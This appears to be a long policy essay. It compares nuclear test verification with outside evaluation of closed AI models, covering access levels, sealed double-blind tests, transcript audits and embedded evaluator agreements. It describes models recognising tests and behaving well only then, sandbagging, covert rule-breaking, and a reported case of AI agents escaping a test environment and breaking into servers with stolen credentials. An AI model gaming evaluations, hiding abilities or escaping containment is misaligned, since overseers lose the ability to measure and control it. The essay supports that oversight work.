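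van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how seismologists turn the strength of the waves into an estimate of the explosion's power, or yield. They use the formula M = A + B log q + a correction, where M is the magnitude of the waves and q is the yield in kilotons. A and B come from earlier explosions of known size. The correction allows for differences in the rock. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the waves, so an equally powerful explosion in Kazakhstan looks larger. When American seismologists applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, they got 300 kilotons.

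In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. This made tests near the limit look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" cheating. Alignment researchers could make a similar error. A test for deception calibrated on one company's models may give misleading results on another's, and a cautious adjustment can lead to a false accusation.

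American officials also argued that seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so the Soviet Union might conduct a 300-kiloton test without being caught. But with that uncertainty, such a test would have less than a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to fall within the limit, and an equal chance of appearing to exceed 600 kilotons. An imperfect measurement can still deter cheating because the cheater does not know which way the error will go.

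Seismologists can also combine estimates from several kinds of wave. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of K and the errors are independent, combining Z of them gives an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of e^(ln K/√Z). For example, combining three estimates that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5.

President Reagan nevertheless wanted measurements on site, with a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and makes it shorter. Instruments track the cable's length, which shows how fast the shock wave is expanding. A larger explosion produces a faster wave, so scientists can calculate the yield if they know the properties of the surrounding rock. The method has its own errors. At a depth of 700 metres, misjudging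 the distance between bomb and cable by one metre changes the estimate for a 150-kiloton explosion by about 50 kilotons.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, first in Nevada in August and then in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada. The American CORRTEX cables gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit, while distant Soviet seismometers gave 140, the planned yield. The Soviet news agency TASS headlined its story "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty. The two results were consistent, since CORRTEX had a declared uncertainty of about 30%. For the Soviet explosion, *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) combined two seismic estimates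 and got 113 kilotons.

The governments then agreed on detailed rules for checking tests, and in September 1990 the US Senate unanimously approved the treaty. The experiment therefore helped politically, but it is less clear that anyone needed CORRTEX. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismometers could do about as well. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials favoured CORRTEX because they wanted to continue testing. CORRTEX needs a hole drilled beforehand, so it cannot detect secret tests or help enforce a complete ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had helped set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so he was not neutral. But a former Pentagon official who opposed a test ban described the same strategy in 1988.

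Independent scientists gained less from the experiment than the two governments did. The Soviet Union had supplied the yields of the joint test and five earlier ones, and publishing them would have helped seismologists calibrate their methods. The US government refused to publish them, even though, according to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviet Union had given permission. As a result, only the two governments could check each other's results.

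### A green light or a red one

Inspectors who want to confirm that a country is dismantling a nuclear warhead have to take measurements that could reveal more about its design. The plutonium inside gives off gamma rays, whose energies show which isotopes (forms of plutonium) are present. The exact mixture may be secret, and showing it to a country without nuclear weapons could also help that country build them. An information barrier is meant to prevent this by taking the secret measurement and revealing only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail.

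In 2007, Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began to develop an information barrier together. Their 2010 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*, describes the system as a gamma-ray detector connected to a box of electronics. The box compares the radiation with the type of material the host has declared, shows a green light if enough of it is present and a red light if not, and then deletes the data. A light is easy to fake, so the two countries designed the system jointly and used ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors can ask the host to swap any component, and can then dismantle the removed parts to look for tampering.

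They tried it out in Norway in June 2009 by pretending to dismantle a bomb. Norway played "Torland", which had nuclear weapons, and Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania". The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The inspectors sealed containers and doors with glue full of glitter, whose random pattern is hard to copy, and photographed each seal so they could compare it later. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. The information barrier gave a green light all four times the inspectors used it, and they were highly confident that they had followed the same object throughout.

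But they could not show that the object had been a real bomb to start with. This is called the initialization problem. The light confirmed only that the declared material was present, and paperwork about the bomb's history proved little unless the inspectors could connect it to a measurement.

Secrecy also hindered a later exercise at a British weapons site. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) says that the hosts would not describe the containers or provide plans of the building. The Norwegian inspectors could not work out where someone might remove material, and left without a suitable inspection plan. By 2015 the information barrier could confirm that the ratio of two isotopes in real plutonium exceeded an agreed threshold, but it was still a research tool.

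The same paper distinguishes trust in another country from confidence in one's own ability to notice cheating. Inspectors can come to like a helpful host and mistake their trust for this confidence. Outside testers who spend months with a company's staff could make the same mistake.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier still collects the secret data and relies on electronics to hide it. The host worries that the device will leak, while the inspector worries that the host has tampered with it. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed never recording the secret. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

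They illustrate it with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the two buckets still match, so did the bags, but Bob can't tell how many marbles came from the bags.

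*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a working version that Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built with neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through an object to a row of detectors behind it. Each detector contains tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so recording the result requires no electronics. Thick or dense parts of the object block more neutrons and leave fewer bubbles. This pattern would normally reveal the object's design, so the host secretly exposes the detectors beforehand, giving each one as many bubbles as a genuine object would prevent.

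Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would collect 1,200 bubbles. In this experiment, an inch of steel blocked 44% of the neutrons and an inch of aluminium blocked 27%. A simple object made of one piece of each metal would give the results below. The fake has aluminium in both places.

| Detector | Preloaded bubbles | Added by genuine object | Total | Added by fake | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
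| Behind the steel | 528 | 672 | 1,200 | 876 | 1,404 |
| Behind the aluminium | 324 | 876 | 1,200 | 876 | 1,200 |
| Beside the object | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

For a genuine object, every detector shows about 1,200 bubbles, a number the inspector knew before the test. The count varies at random by about 35, the square root of 1,200, so the extra 204 bubbles behind the fake's missing steel stand out clearly. If the host preloaded exactly 528 bubbles every time, the total would vary less than it should, and an inspector who repeated the test often enough could work out how many were preloaded. The preload therefore has to vary at random in the same way as the measurement.

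A dishonest host might prepare a preload to match the fake. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead known to be genuine, and randomly chooses which set of detectors to use with each object. With one reference and one fake, the host has an even chance of escaping detection in a single test, but only a 1 in 32 chance of escaping it in five tests in a row.

If a host cheats, its chance of escaping detection in one round is at most 1/n + β(1 − 1/n), where n is the number of objects including the reference and β is the chance that a mismatched object passes by luck. With ten objects and a β of 0.1, the limit is 19%. Cheating could also expose the host's secrets, because a mismatch leaves a visible pattern.

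Philippe and colleagues used blocks of steel and aluminium under a metal hood in place of a warhead. Their system confirmed that an identical object matched the reference and could detect objects that differed significantly, though they tested only one angle and one neutron energy. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes a version, tested only in simulations, that uses slower neutrons to examine the bomb material itself. Both methods need a genuine reference, so the initialization problem remains. Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors could pick a warhead from a missile in active service, where a country would be unlikely to keep a fake.

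### What carries over to AI models

Some of these methods would suit AI quite well. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) suggests that similar techniques could compare confidential data without measuring it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that would work as a very large information barrier. Rival states would inspect it together, then use it to run computations on one another's private data. They think states cannot yet verify rules about what happens in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. In their view, states can already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared goal, which would include a joint research programme.

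AI models are harder to inspect than warheads because they are easy to copy. A company could show inspectors a well-behaved model while it ran a copy without safeguards in another building. The inspectors could be right about the first model and still know little about what the company was doing. This is one reason Harack and colleagues concentrate on chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count and watch.

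A developer can also change a model after the inspection. Software can calculate a short number from the model's file, called a cryptographic hash, that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could record the hash of the model they tested and later ask for the hash of the one in use, without seeing the weights. This is much easier than sealing a bomb with glitter to reveal tampering. But the inspectors would need to know that the computer was running the file it reported. A company may also change a model's instructions or give it new tools, which can alter its behaviour while the weights and their hash stay the same.

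The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave well only until it is over, or hide an ability (sandbagging). The Culham team did not face this problem, because T-3's plasma had the same temperature whether or not anyone shone a laser through it. A double-blind evaluation, which hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the tester, protects both sides' secrets, but the model could still guess that it is being tested. Inspectors would also have to examine records of ordinary use or the computation inside the model, which would require more access than the Culham team had through T-3's windows.

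Physicists also agreed on what temperature meant and how it affected scattered light, whereas alignment researchers have no comparable measure of honesty and no model that everyone accepts as aligned to use as a reference. Culham had worked on its laser method for five years before taking it to Moscow. Rival laboratories could prepare similarly by developing tests together on open-weight models, including some they had trained to deceive, before using those tests to settle an argument about a closed model.

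## Giving outside researchers secure access to closed AI models

Researchers who develop a test on open-weight models can't learn what it would show about a closed model until the developer lets outsiders run it there. Developers have allowed some outside testing for years. OpenAI has let independent organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and before releasing GPT-5 it arranged outside tests for deception, hacking skill and attempts to evade oversight. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and agreed to let evaluators work inside the companies.

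### Six levels of access

| What the developer gives | What an outsider can do with it | A claim it can test | What stays uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and answers | Send prompts and read the replies | The model refuses requests for weapons advice | How it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | The safeguards survive light retraining | Why they survive or fail |
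| Internal activations | Record and alter the computation behind an answer | The model does not represent its own statement as false | Whether the detector works on new kinds of lie |
| Weights | Run and modify the model freely | Someone else can repeat the developer's results | Whether the public is using the same model |
| Training records | Read the data, the rewards and the results of earlier versions | Training did not reward deception | Whether the records are complete |
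| Staff and documents | Interview people and read internal reports | Monitors cover all use inside the company | Whether the answers are candid |

These levels of access are not cumulative. For example, someone who has the weights may know nothing about the training data, and someone who has interviewed the staff may never have used the model.

The easiest access for developers to offer is letting outside researchers question a model and read its answers. If a developer says that its model never explains how to make nerve gas, researchers can disprove the claim with a single answer that does so, but they can't prove it however many questions they ask. Researchers learn more if they can also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Developers often hide this reasoning from customers, and it sometimes shows a model planning to mislead the user.

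Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on new examples. An outsider can do this on the developer's computers without receiving the weights, and it is a good way to detect sandbagging. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hacking problems, then 70% of a fresh set after a tester trains it on twenty worked solutions. Twenty examples are too few to teach that much, so the model probably already had the skill.

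Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while producing an answer. Researchers can record them while a model tells the truth and while it follows an instruction to lie, then train a simple detector to tell the two apart. The detector may flag an answer even when its text looks innocent. But a lie told on instruction may produce different activations from one the model tells for its own ends, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence of honesty.

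Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, said in October that repeating a developer's experiments in full may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that testing a model alone can mislead, because the software around it (the "harness") may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

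Sending the weights to every evaluator would also give thieves more places to steal them from. METR, an American nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, reported two security incidents (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near-misses. Evaluators therefore usually work with closed models on the developer's machines.

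Training records matter because a model can be dangerous before it is finished. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is paid to check models for signs that they covertly work against their developers. It therefore has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

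Documents let an outsider examine the company's reasoning. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). A reviewer with this access can find a bad argument but has to take most of the underlying facts on trust.

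It makes sense to decide what access evaluators need based on the claims they will test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lists four such claims. An evaluator with only the finished model could properly investigate just one of them, which concerns whether strong tests provoke models to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo needs training data and earlier versions of the model to check that training did not encourage subversion, records of internal use to check that models have not attempted it inside the company, and raw reasoning to check that such attempts would show up there.

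### The model and the test in a sealed computer

Sometimes the evaluator also has information to protect, such as the questions in a biological-weapons test. A double-blind evaluation hides the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. It works like the information barriers that inspectors designed for warheads, but uses a computer instead of a radiation detector.

The usual design relies on secure hardware, a processor that can keep part of its memory encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. A test would go like this:

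1. The developer and the evaluator read the program that will run the test and agree on what may leave the computer, for example one score rounded to the nearest 5%.
2. The processor starts the program in its protected memory and signs a statement that includes the program's hash, the short number that changes if anyone alters a file.
3. Each side compares that hash with the hash of the program it read. If they match, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, along with the keys to unlock them.
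4. The program puts the questions to the model and marks the answers inside the protected memory.
5. The program releases the score and erases everything else.

The agreed score can leak a secret. If an evaluator could run the test repeatedly, changing one question each time, small differences in the score would reveal how the model answered each question. The two sides therefore have to limit the number of runs as well as what the result contains.

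Recent AI chips and server processors support this kind of protection, which usually slows work on large models only modestly. The main expense is adapting the developer's software and having both sides inspect it. In an early trial, the nonprofit OpenMined worked with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, using a small public model and public questions in place of secret ones. Double-blind tests of the largest closed models are not yet routine.

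The hardware is also less secure than the description suggests. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from the leading designs using equipment costing under $1,000. Whoever hosts the computer would have that access. Rivals could keep it at a neutral site and guard it jointly, but they would still have to trust the manufacturer. That is awkward for a Chinese laboratory because American companies design most of the suitable chips.

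A sealed test also stops the evaluator from noticing mistakes. A model may score badly because it misread the format of the questions or because a safeguard blocked a harmless question, and the evaluator can't distinguish these problems from ignorance using a rounded score. Evaluators learn much more if they can read the answers in a locked room at the developer's office. This requires little technology but takes a lot of skilled people's time, and the developer has to trust those people instead of a chip.

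### Checking 60 transcripts out of 10,000

Most evidence about a closed model comes from tests that the developer has already run. An outsider can check the records of these tests with fairly little effort if the developer first commits to the records.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 test conversations with its model and reports that the model deceived nobody. The company adds random characters to each transcript, so that nobody can work out the text by guessing, and then hashes it. It pairs the hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it publishes. If it later changes a word in any transcript, that transcript will no longer match the published hash. To prove that a particular transcript was in the set, the company needs to show only that transcript and about 14 other hashes.

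The auditor then picks 60 transcripts at random. The order is essential because a company that knew the choice in advance could alter those 60. For each transcript, the auditor reruns the prompt on the same model with the same settings and compares the new reply with the recorded one. The model should also have a published hash, or the company could substitute a different model for the rerun. Small differences between computers can change a model's wording, so the auditor has to use matching equipment or check how likely the model was to produce the recorded reply.

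If the company falsified 5% of the transcripts, each random pick has a 95% chance of being genuine. The chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%, so the auditor catches at least one falsified transcript about 95% of the time. A sample of 60 works almost as well for a million transcripts as for 10,000.

The method is much weaker when the company falsifies only a few well-chosen transcripts, and this case matters most because serious misbehaviour is often rare. If 1% of the transcripts are false, an auditor who samples 60 has only about a 45% chance of finding one, and needs to sample roughly 300 to get back to 95%. Suppose the model deceived someone in 20 of the 10,000 conversations and the company rewrote just those. The auditor would have an 11% chance of finding one with 60 samples, and would need to check about 1,400 transcripts for a 95% chance.

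A sample also can't show what the company left out. The company might have run 12,000 tests and committed to only the best 10,000. The questions might have been too easy, or the model it tested might not be the one it sells. Even if all 10,000 transcripts are genuine, they record only what the model did during tests. A company can reduce the problem of missing tests by committing to the list of questions before running them, and an auditor can reduce it further by adding their own questions.

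Commitments are ready to use. An ordinary laptop can hash 10,000 transcripts in seconds, and the main burden is giving the auditor access to the model for the reruns.

Zero-knowledge proofs, the idea behind the bubble detectors for warheads, could make the reruns unnecessary. The company would attach to each reply a mathematical proof that a model with the published hash produced it. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. But the proofs are slow to make. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which normally takes a fraction of a second. A long reply needs hundreds or thousands of passes, and the best closed models are probably much larger. Later systems may be faster, but for now proofs suit occasional spot checks. Proving how a company trained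 a model would take far more computation, since training itself requires vastly more than answering a question.

### Who chooses, who redacts

The parties still have to negotiate who writes the questions and who may read the answers, because none of these techniques determines either. Three recent arrangements had quite different terms on both points.

| | Anthropic and OpenAI test each other, 2025 | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 |
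| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Each other's public models, with some safeguards off | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Varies by assessor, within an agreed scope |
| Who chooses the questions | The company doing the testing | Largely METR | The assessor, within the agreed scope |
| Who may redact | No such right announced | Anthropic, in predefined categories | OpenAI, for confidential information |
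| Who may delay publication | No such right announced | No such right announced | OpenAI may ask for a delay |
| Veto | None announced | None | None over unfavourable findings, but some subjects are off limits |

In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic explained in VentureBeat that this helped because designing simulated high-stakes situations involves more choices than any single team can explore. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 model better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, a result that is easier to believe because it doesn't favor Anthropic. But the models were already on sale, so anyone with an account could have run most of the tests, and neither company had to show the other how it trained its models.

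Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that US competition law may also deter AI companies from joint testing, even where it would be lawful, because regulators scrutinize rivals that share sensitive information. In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on what was allowed. An independent evaluator that works with each company separately avoids much of this problem.

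Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received desks and company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and conclusions. It cannot veto those conclusions, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them.

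Three weeks later, METR published a report that shows how much redaction can remove. From August to October, METR had studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. For this study Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

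Readers therefore know how large the gap is but can't fill it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR preferred a figure of about two, partly for reasons contained in the redacted evidence.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore could not check METR's review of Anthropic.

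Redaction does not always restrict research this much. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. All four companies provided their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The subject of the study probably explains the difference. How fast a company is progressing, and why, is among its most valuable commercial secrets, whereas evidence that a model misbehaves is embarrassing but less useful to a competitor. This is encouraging for alignment research that does not involve training methods.

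OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, but each organisation has its own scope. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and may set its own priorities there. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study the inside of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings.

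The nonprofit Transluce has published the terms of its access to OpenAI's models in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study, starting in December, of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish any results about such models. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

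The ban on discussing internal models is a serious limit because those models may be the company's strongest. The public could learn that OpenAI's tests work well on the models it sells, while a committee reads that the same tests fail on a more capable internal model.

In a four-month pilot, Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights to explain its own limits "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential. An honest company gives up little by granting these rights, and they should be a minimum condition of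 any joint programme.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the gap may narrow.

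### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company depend on its employees to tell them where to look, so many people in the field paid attention when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October, citing reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

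A week later, both sides gave public accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had done.

The researchers disputed this in an open letter, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes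 OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter also warned that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company that gives evaluators access has to enforce some rules about what its staff may share with them, and the researchers may have broken those rules. It is equally possible that the rules were unclear or that OpenAI used them as a pretext. In any case, employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs will probably tell the next evaluator less.

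A joint programme could lower this risk by writing down in advance what employees may discuss with evaluators, and by letting someone other than the employer judge alleged breaches. OpenAI's November agreements contain written rules on conversations with staff, but these protect the company's information better than they protect the staff, because they let OpenAI decide whether to confirm what an employee has said.

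### Whether these evaluators are outsiders

Some critics think evaluators in this position cannot check anything. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no power that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR staff from auditing Anthropic.

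The point about numbers is fair. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had about two and a half full-time people on the autumn study, and they held about fifteen interviews in eleven weeks. A team of that size cannot monitor a large company, but it can investigate a few well-chosen claims, which is a more modest job than Gyges has in mind.

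METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work but accepts free use of the company's models. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's August 2026 risk report, which discussed whether AI might soon automate AI research dangerously. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Publishing this finding suggests that METR was not merely trying to please Anthropic. However, the disagreement was mild, and METR's independence will face a harder test when a finding could delay a profitable model.

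Gyges's objection about power is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be selective about which disagreements it pursues. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence, which suggests that it also sees this weakness.

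METR's work at Anthropic only just counts as outside verification. METR's staff are not Anthropic employees, and Anthropic cannot dictate their conclusions, but it can control their access and much of their evidence. METR is also American, which is a problem for an international programme. The Chinese government has little reason to accept its word about an American company, just as physicists at Princeton would not accept Soviet measurements of plasma temperature in 1968.

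The partners could improve these arrangements without making anything public. A company could give the unredacted evidence to a second team that the first had no part in choosing, and ask whether the second team reached the same conclusion. That would have helped the British committee, which needed to know whether METR's judgment was sound more than it needed Anthropic's secrets. Critics and rival governments could nominate members of the second team, subject to security checks. A contract could guarantee access for a fixed period, so that a company would have to act publicly if it expelled an evaluator early.

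### When a model recognises the test

All of these arrangements are weaker if the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Tests often contain clues such as invented company names, a conveniently placed folder of secrets, or an implausibly easy opportunity to misbehave.

Apollo and OpenAI found direct evidence of the problem in 2025, when they trained models to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. The training cut the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% across a large set of tests. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Making them more aware of being tested reduced covert actions, and making them less aware increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at spotting tests.

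A model that recognises when it is being tested can make a measurement much too low. Suppose a model deceives its users in 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. In 1,000 tests, an evaluator would expect to see 2 deceptions instead of 20, and would report a rate of 0.2%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. Checking that the transcripts were genuine would not reveal the error, because they all would be.

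In the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) treat outside researchers' limited access to closed models as a major practical obstacle to safety testing. They call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for secure access so that independent third parties can run them.

Deeper access helps evaluators account for a model recognising that it is being tested. Evaluators who can read the raw chain of thought can count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test, and publish that figure next to the result. Those with access to activations can also suppress internal signals linked to recognising a test. When Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. Records of real use are better still, because the model had no test to recognise.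 Apollo plans to use such records to look for subversion during OpenAI's internal use, though rare misconduct is hard to find among millions of ordinary conversations, and users' privacy limits who may read them.

Double-blind evaluation makes the problem worse. A model inside a sealed computer lacks its usual tools and surroundings, and their absence may reveal to it that it is being tested. An evaluator who receives only a score cannot see whether the model's reasoning mentioned the test. Double-blind evaluation therefore provides the weakest evidence about deception, even though it best protects both sides' secrets. It is better suited to measuring dangerous knowledge. The main worry there is that a model may hide what it can do, and evaluators can partly counter this by fine-tuning the model inside the sealed computer before they test it.

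## Joint AI safety work across borders today

Governments and scientists from different countries have set up joint AI safety tests, shared funds and regular meetings. The American and Chinese governments have had an official dialogue on AI safety since September 2026.

Much of this cooperation consists of exchanging views. In joint research, people from different countries produce a new result together, such as a measurement or a tested method. A shared list of research priorities does not meet that definition, though it may be useful.

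| Effort | What is shared | What is withheld | What it has produced | Joint research? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Test methods, prompts and scores | Weapons-related tests | Three joint testing exercises by July 2025 | Yes |
| Alignment Project | Money, computing power and published research | The backers' closed models | About 60 grants in eight countries | Partly |
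| US–China academic papers | Methods, data and code | Closed models' weights | More than 100 papers a year at one conference | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | A review of published evidence | Unpublished company and government evidence | Two full editions | No |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Joint statements | The discussions | Proposed "red lines" for AI | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Research priorities and advice on AI agents | Sensitive intellectual property | Two editions | No |
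| US–China official dialogue | Views on risks | Most details of the talks | A promise to set up an alert channel | No |

### Testing the same model in several countries

Nine countries, including the United States and Britain, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with the European Union in 2024. China was not a founding member, and in 2025 it set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

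Since then, the British and American institutes and the network have all dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name suggests a narrower purpose, although the network's joint work already mostly concerned measurement.

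For the first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They measured its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to invent facts. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. Without knowing this, two governments that got different scores for the same model might suspect each other of cheating.

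Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025. The institutes put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered crime, privacy and intellectual property, and some were designed to get round the models' safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. People and an AI model both graded the answers, and the AI grader's reliability also varied by language.

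The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led that on hacking. The institutes used public benchmarks and were more interested in problems of method than in scores. Their published accounts of the second and third exercises list nine participants, and the United States is not among them.

These tests were easy for the institutes to share because they relied largely on public material. For the same reason, they reveal little about the most capable closed models. Britain and the United States went further in late 2024, when they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published a joint report.

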